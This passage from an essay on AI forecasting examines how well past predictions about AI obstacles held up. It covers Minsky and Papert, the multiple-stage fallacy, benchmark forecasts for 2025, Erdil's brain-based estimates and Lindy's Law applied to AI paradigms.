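The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also more than θ, which contradicts the third condition. No weights can meet all the conditions, so longer training won't help.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could solve only very limited kinds of problems. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for research on neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing". The proof was correct, but it covered only one design, and adding a layer removes the difficulty above. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Researchers still had to find a good way to train networks with several layers, and eventually they did.

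Several rows of the table follow the same pattern. Lake and Baroni's networks really couldn't "jump twice" in 2017. Marcus was largely right that larger models alone wouldn't learn to reason, but a new way of training the same kind of model was enough. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus this way too, arguing that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the hand-written rules of his day. That reading would make Dreyfus right about nearly everything, but it is hard to reconcile with his call for an entirely different sort of computer.

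A more recent example is hierarchical planning, one of the obstacles in *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*. Agents now divide programming jobs that last days into smaller steps. But the post's sandwich example also includes stepping over a cat on the kitchen floor, and robots still can't work reliably in a cluttered kitchen.

Sometimes the limits of a method really are the limits of the whole approach. Forty years of work on Cyc, for example, did not overcome the limits of hand-written knowledge. To predict this, a critic needs an argument that also covers versions of the approach that nobody has built yet. Dreyfus's horse race example and LeCun's formula were both meant to be that general, and both sounded convincing when they were new, but only Dreyfus's argument held up.

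### Whether the pattern is partly an illusion

All four explanations assume that forecasters really have misjudged obstacles unusually often. Part of that impression may come from how people record and remember forecasts.

Many forecasts are too vague to test, so whether they count as correct depends on who scores them. In 1978 John McCarthy reportedly said that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but learned little because so many were stated too imprecisely to judge.

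Shifting definitions also make verdicts about AI unstable. Newman sympathetically explains that people stop calling something intelligence once a computer does it because solving the problem shows them that it didn't need general intelligence. Mitchell notes that "common sense" has become an umbrella term for whatever current AI lacks. Machines acquired common sense around 2020 if the term means what the Winograd schemas tested, but they can never acquire it if the term means whatever they still get wrong.

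People also remember bold errors best. Suppose 30 of 100 forecasts are wrong, and people later retell half of the wrong ones but only one in twenty of the right ones. They will retell 15 wrong forecasts and 3 or 4 right ones, so about 80 percent of the retold forecasts will be wrong, compared with 30 percent of all forecasts.

Mitchell's paper contains two examples of this filter. She quotes Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that Simon went on to list the jobs people would probably keep, including manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. Mitchell also quotes Claude Shannon's confident 1961 prediction that something like the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years. Few people quote his more cautious remark that year about translation.

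This objection weakens any claim about how often forecasters are wrong, including any count of the seven verdicts. It can't explain every error, because the 2022 tournament collected its forecasts before anyone knew the results, and the forecasters still underestimated progress in mathematics. But they were predicting scores and dates, not obstacles. The lists of limitations that the AAAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025 will be a fairer test of obstacle forecasts, since nobody chose them for having failed.

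### Forecasts that were right

Simon's list of jobs is one of the best forecasts of its time of what would block more general AI, though he expected everything else far too early. Sixty-six years later, robots still struggle with irregular objects in cluttered places, and many people still prefer human caregivers.

Shannon was again suitably cautious in 1963. He wrote that first-rate translation would require computers to have at least "some primitive notion" of meaning, and called this step formidable. He also thought that simulating the brain's neurons was important in the long run but would produce few spectacular results for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Success took longer than that and came from much simpler networks.

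Bar-Hillel was right about what translation programs lacked, Dreyfus about hand-written rules, Lighthill about the prospects for general systems before 2000, Moravec and Brooks about robots, Chollet about scaling, and Sevilla and colleagues about chip packaging and memory. Most of them described what existing methods couldn't do, but predicted what would replace those methods less well or not at all.

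Good forecasts would have been hard to pick out at the time. Armstrong and colleagues observe that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's report. Leading experts wrote the proposal and divided the problem sensibly into parts, whereas Dreyfus had no background in AI. Muehlhauser guesses that Dreyfus's report would have been persuasive even in 1965, but admits that nobody can now read it without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

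## Predicting when an obstacle will fall

A forecaster who can't identify the next obstacle can still try to predict when AI will get past it. People have tried multiplying the probabilities of the necessary steps, extending a trend, comparing AI's resources with the brain's, and counting how long the field has already waited.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten events that would all have to happen before AI could do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. For each event, they estimated the chance that it would happen by 2043 if the earlier ones did. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting tournaments.

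| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
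| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Even someone who thought each of the ten was 80 percent likely would end up at 11 percent.

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 percent chance of passing each, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent. By late March Trump had passed four of them. With a 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two, his overall chance would have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

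The multiplication itself is sound, provided that each chance takes account of everything the earlier successes would reveal. In practice, people rarely go high enough. Suppose that general AI is either easy or hard to build, with even odds, and takes five steps. If it is easy, each step has a 90 percent chance of success, and if it is hard, 10 percent. Beforehand, every step looks 50 percent likely, and multiplying five of those gives 3 percent. The true chance is

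½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 percent.

Success at the first step is strong evidence that the problem is easy, so the second step then has an 82 percent chance of success, the third 89 percent, and the last two about 90 percent each. A forecaster who has learned to distrust high confidence will hesitate to give numbers that high.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They said their probabilities were conditional and that they had assumed, for example, that a world close to general AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's. They also kept the steps general to avoid assuming a particular design.

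That defense works better for chips than for the rest of the list. Progress on one step can make up for slow progress on another. A better algorithm can make up for expensive chips, and an AI that can do engineering but can't cook could still help design the robots. The table also has five rows for events that could delay AI and none for events that could speed it up, such as a war that makes governments spend more.

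Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but there is some evidence about the 40 percent chance it gave to AI learning faster than humans. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that people learn most jobs by practicing, one attempt after another. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés, improving its technique after each, can't finish sooner than a human chef. Coding agents have since learned to do days of work from existing text and from practice on problems that a program can check. So this step was easier than they expected for software, though it may be as hard as they thought for jobs that require physical practice, such as cooking.

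*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, which optimists can make. Someone who lists ten ways around an obstacle, gives each a 10 percent chance of working, and adds up the chances will conclude that at least one is certain to work. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 65 percent, and it would be lower if several depended on the same idea.

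### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation doesn't need a list of steps. The best recent evidence about short-range forecasts comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, which Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Few explained their reasoning, but many of those who did were extending past rates of growth. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

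| Benchmark | Starting score given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in scores, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Binksmith and colleagues had also given them a starting score of 35 percent, not knowing that OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45 percent in a US government test. Starting from 45, the 27-point rise respondents expected would have given a forecast of 72 instead of 62, so the low starting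 score could explain about half of the error.

These forecasts were much better than those of the 2022 tournament, partly because they looked only a year ahead. The respondents also followed AI closely. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but those who expected this to happen later did about as well, so optimism alone doesn't explain their success.

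Timing probably mattered more. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, in the middle of the survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. On FrontierMath, the early group's median forecast was about 30 points too low, and o3 had passed it before the forecast year began. The later group's median was about 10 points too high. The overall figure of 40 percent was nearly perfect because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions.

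Two-thirds of the respondents already knew that an obstacle had fallen and only had to estimate how far the new method would go in a year. Participants in the 2022 tournament did not know that reasoning models would arrive during the period they were forecasting. The early group in AI Digest's survey was in a similar position and, at least in mathematics, made a similar mistake.

Extending a trend also led forecasters to underestimate AI companies' revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as before, but it grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure of. Between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the result for the benchmarks, but only 58 percent did for revenue.

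Even when a curve is steady, a forecaster has to choose which part of it to extrapolate from. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon would grow from about 5 hours to 24 by December. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a few more because recent growth might have been faster. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that her forecast already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

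Forecasters still find it hard to beat a simple trend. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a rule that continued the current trend. But the questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and the rule did well partly because many of the quantities being forecast changed slowly.

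### Reasoning from the brain

Forecasters have no trend to extend for a task that AI can't do at all. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation fails here because forecasters imagine future AI as a better version of the current kind. As an example, he reprints Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics.

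Erdil makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20 percent of work that language models could affect, assumed that about a quarter of it would be worth the cost of automating, and applied a modest saving to that portion. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models, but not for systems that will do things no current model can.

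His alternative starts from the fact that the brain can do these tasks. For any mental task that people can do, Erdil argues, four resources should be enough:

| Resource | Source of the figure |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second to run the system | Estimated speed of the brain |
| 10²⁴ operations to train it | The brain's total by about age 30 |
| A training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolution-like search could find in far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations | Size of the human genome, and physical limits on how much computing evolution could have done |
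| As much training data as a person gets in a lifetime of learning | Human learning |

Erdil thinks developers already have enough computation and data for most tasks, so what they lack is the algorithm. To estimate when they will find it, he starts with all the computation they have used so far, probably between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations. He assumes that the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up at each further factor of ten until 10⁴⁵. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three factors of ten. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance is

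3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 20 percent.

Starting from 10²⁶, it is 16 percent. Erdil halves the 20 percent to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can use extra computation to make up for a worse algorithm.

The weakest part of Erdil's estimate is the assumption that every tenfold increase in computing is equally promising. Erdil chose it because nobody knows of a better one, and it largely determines the result. Developers also use most of their computation to train and run models with existing algorithms, so a thousandfold increase in computing doesn't mean a thousandfold increase in the search for new ones.

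The estimate of the brain's speed is just as uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure. They calculate that a human-level system would have cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, but with Erdil's figure the cost would be $1 to $10 an hour. At that cost, the step to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 16 percent chance would hardly be an obstacle.

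Arguments like Moravec's paradox have been better at predicting which tasks AI will master first than when it will master them. In March 2025, Erdil used the paradox to argue that scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than economists supposed. AI agents have since answered open research questions, while robots still struggle in kitchens. His prediction was somewhat easier to make because o3 had already shown how fast mathematical reasoning was improving.

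### Counting the years already waited

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who think that language models can't become general AI and that the field needs a new paradigm. He argues that one might come soon. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Researchers invented the Transformer nine years before he wrote, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine more years.

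He doesn't state the formula, but it follows from one assumption, that today is equally likely to be any point in the gap between two advances. Let T be the time since the last advance. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within a further time t only if that share is greater than T ÷ (T + t), and the probability of this is

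P = 1 − T ÷ (T + t) = t ÷ (T + t).

Setting P to one quarter gives t = T ÷ 3. Alexander gets his main claim from this, a 25 percent chance of an advance as big as the Transformer within three years, or as big as deep learning within about five. The formula also has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite.

The result depends mostly on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander uses the two middle rows below. The other two rows start from other advances on his list of landmarks.

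| Last comparable advance | T in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander's list allows a rough test of the rule. In 1990, 23 years after the 1967 advance, the rule would have put the median date for the next one at 2013, close to the 2010 he gives for deep learning. In 1970, it would have put the median at 1973 and given only a 7 percent chance of a wait as long as the actual 40 years. But he made the list afterwards, from the advances that led to today's chatbots. Adding the method for training networks with several layers, which researchers popularized in 1986, would split the longest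 gap in two.

The gaps on the list also get shorter, from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. Alexander thinks that growing numbers of researchers have roughly offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries, and that AI's own contributions will now speed up progress. The shorter gaps may support this, but people also remember recent advances in more detail, which could make the gaps look shorter.

The next big advance may also not be the one that a particular obstacle requires. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989. If we count from then, the rule gives a 25 percent chance of a solution by about 2038 and a median date of 2063. If we count instead from the arrival of reasoning models, it gives a 25 percent chance of a new paradigm within months. The rule doesn't determine which estimate is relevant to continual learning.

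Alexander also argues, without relying on the rule, that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the ideas they already had, and then more progress. This fits 2024 fairly well, when developers were gaining less from larger pretraining runs and turned to reinforcement learning, but it fits robot hands badly because researchers have already spent decades trying ideas for them.

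### What made obstacles fall sooner or later

All four methods use surprisingly little information about how researchers would attack a given obstacle. In practice, that made a large difference.

Attempts that took little time and few resources helped most clearly in games. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out, whereas Waymo had been working on driving for 14 years by 2023. A game of Go takes almost no computer time, but a car has to drive real streets, and people have to review what it did. Simulated streets help only as far as their designers already understand real ones.

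Answers that a program can check have the same effect on office work. By February 2026, according to Cotra, agents could write a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), though not perfectly. Either would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the 12-hour horizon METR had measured that month. These jobs differ in having very precise specifications. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or even decades. The forecast covered only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and for 90 percent reliability the predicted task length was closer to hours or days.

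Existing text made common sense learnable, but radiology shows that plentiful data isn't always enough. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. By 2023 US regulators had approved about 200 radiology algorithms, but radiologists were in short supply worldwide. Hospitals restricted access to their scans, an algorithm that worked in one hospital often failed in another, and radiologists also spend much of their time discussing findings with other doctors.

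The effect of concentrated effort is harder to separate from the effects of the other conditions, because companies spend most where they expect quick results. Fairly small teams built programs that mastered Go, while companies and investors spent about $100 billion on driverless cars in a decade and still missed nearly all their deadlines. Too little effort can also leave a problem unsolved. The OpenWorm project set out to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons, and its leaders expected to succeed by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. In 2023 the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat, but companies had little commercial reason to work on it.

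Researchers are putting plenty of effort into AI that learns on the job, but a realistic attempt takes months, there is no accepted way to score it, and employers own most of the useful records. This suggests the problem will be solved slowly, unless someone finds a quick test that predicts how well an agent will be doing after six months.
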